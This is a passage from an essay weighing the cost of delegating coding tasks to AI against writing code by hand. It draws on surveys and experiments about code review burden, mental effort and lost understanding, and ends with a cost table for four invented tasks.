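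*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews and 2,590 survey responses from one large software company. Writing code with AI increased the burden on reviewers, partly because they received more and larger pull requests and partly because some authors took too little responsibility for their code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In that survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

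AI tools may also lead developers to work more in their free time. Multitudes, another company that sells software for tracking engineering work, found that developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but submitted 19.6% more changes outside their normal hours, according to Scientific American. The company's report doesn't prove that AI caused either change. But a firm that counts merged pull requests and ignores the work done outside normal hours will overestimate the saving.

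### Mental effort

The time a task takes doesn't measure how tiring it is. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read short Java programs, sometimes with access to Google's Gemini, and then answer questions about them without it. The students had to press a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which happened every few seconds. People respond more slowly to such a signal when their main task takes more mental effort.

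Responses were 11.2% slower when the students had AI help, and still 6.9% slower during the questions, after the AI was gone. The students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. Despite the paper's title, they didn't rate reading with AI as significantly easier. Their workload ratings were also about the same, so they apparently didn't notice the extra effort.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether AI saves professionals effort on real code. The programs had at most about 70 lines, and many students got every question right, so there was little room for AI to improve their understanding. Some of the extra effort probably came from switching between the code and a chat window. About a quarter of the students read the AI's explanations instead of the code, which might save time but wouldn't help them catch a mistake in the explanation.

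An experiment by Anthropic found a clearer loss of understanding. Engineers who used AI while working with an unfamiliar library were slightly faster, though not by a statistically significant amount, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about it afterwards, Scientific American reports. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. This is a real disadvantage if the same people later have to review changes to the code.

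### The case for each side

People who doubt that review saves time argue that reading unfamiliar code means reconstructing its author's reasoning. Someone writing `read_user_file` by hand has to decide where `user` and `name` come from, but a reviewer sees only the finished lines and has to work out which values the site has already checked, what else calls the function, and whether the author considered `../`. This can take nearly as long as writing the function, and skipping it lets defects through. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, similarly doubts that human review can make up for how often coding assistants make mistakes.

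The earlier evidence that reviewers miss many known flaws supports part of this argument, but it isn't specific to AI-written code. Surveys also don't show that most people find AI-written code harder to review. BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* reports that in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 40% of less-experienced developers said reviewing AI-written code takes more effort than reviewing human code.

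The opposing argument is that nobody has to rebuild the author's reasoning if other evidence is easier to get. Property-based tests and AI reviewers can do part of the checking, and a team can ask agents for small patches. If such measures halved the expected harm in the 60-minute example and required no extra attention, the total for delegation would be 49 minutes, again less than for writing the code.

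This works well when the checks cover the requirement that matters, but the evidence that AI review relieves people is weak. At the company Murphy-Hill studied, using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests, though overloaded teams may be more likely to use it, which would hide a benefit. By contrast, *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* (Ng) reports that users of AI review submitted pull requests 82% smaller than non-users' and were about twice as productive. If productivity means the number of pull requests, as the title suggests, then twice as many at 18% of the size contain only about a third as much changed code. The smaller changes may well be easier to review, but the doubling doesn't show that more work got done.

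### Which tasks to delegate

The table applies the cost model to four invented tasks. All times are in minutes unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Writing by hand | Instructions and review | Expected rework | Extra expected harm | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that converts some data once | 60 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Translating an old program that can serve as the test oracle | 40 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 11 hours |
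| A two-line fix in code the developer knows well | 10 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| A rule about which customers can see which files | 60 | 25 | 12 | 120 | 157 |

The script is easy to delegate because a mistake does little harm and the developer can inspect the converted data without reading much code. The translation is easy to delegate because a machine can compare the new program with the old one. In Sonar's survey, developers rated AI most effective for writing documentation, explaining existing code, building new prototypes and generating tests, and were less confident in its handling of complex existing code. These ratings fit the pattern in the first two rows, although they are opinions, not measurements.

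The two-line fix takes more work to explain and review than to write, like the familiar tasks on which AI tools slowed developers in METR's first trial. If an agent needed only the bug report, reviewing its fix could take less work than writing one by hand.

For the access rule, the table assumes that delegation adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a leak whose harm is equivalent to 100 hours. A developer who writes the rule by hand can cause the same leak, so the result depends on this 2-point difference, which no study has measured for such tasks. If the developer first writes a test that requests every other customer's files, the extra risk might fall to 0.2 points, or 12 minutes of expected harm. The total for delegating would then be 49 minutes plus the time to write the test, which is still less than the total for writing the rule by hand if the test takes less than 11 minutes.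 If the developer would write the same test for handwritten code anyway, it adds the same time to both options, and delegation saves the full 11 minutes.
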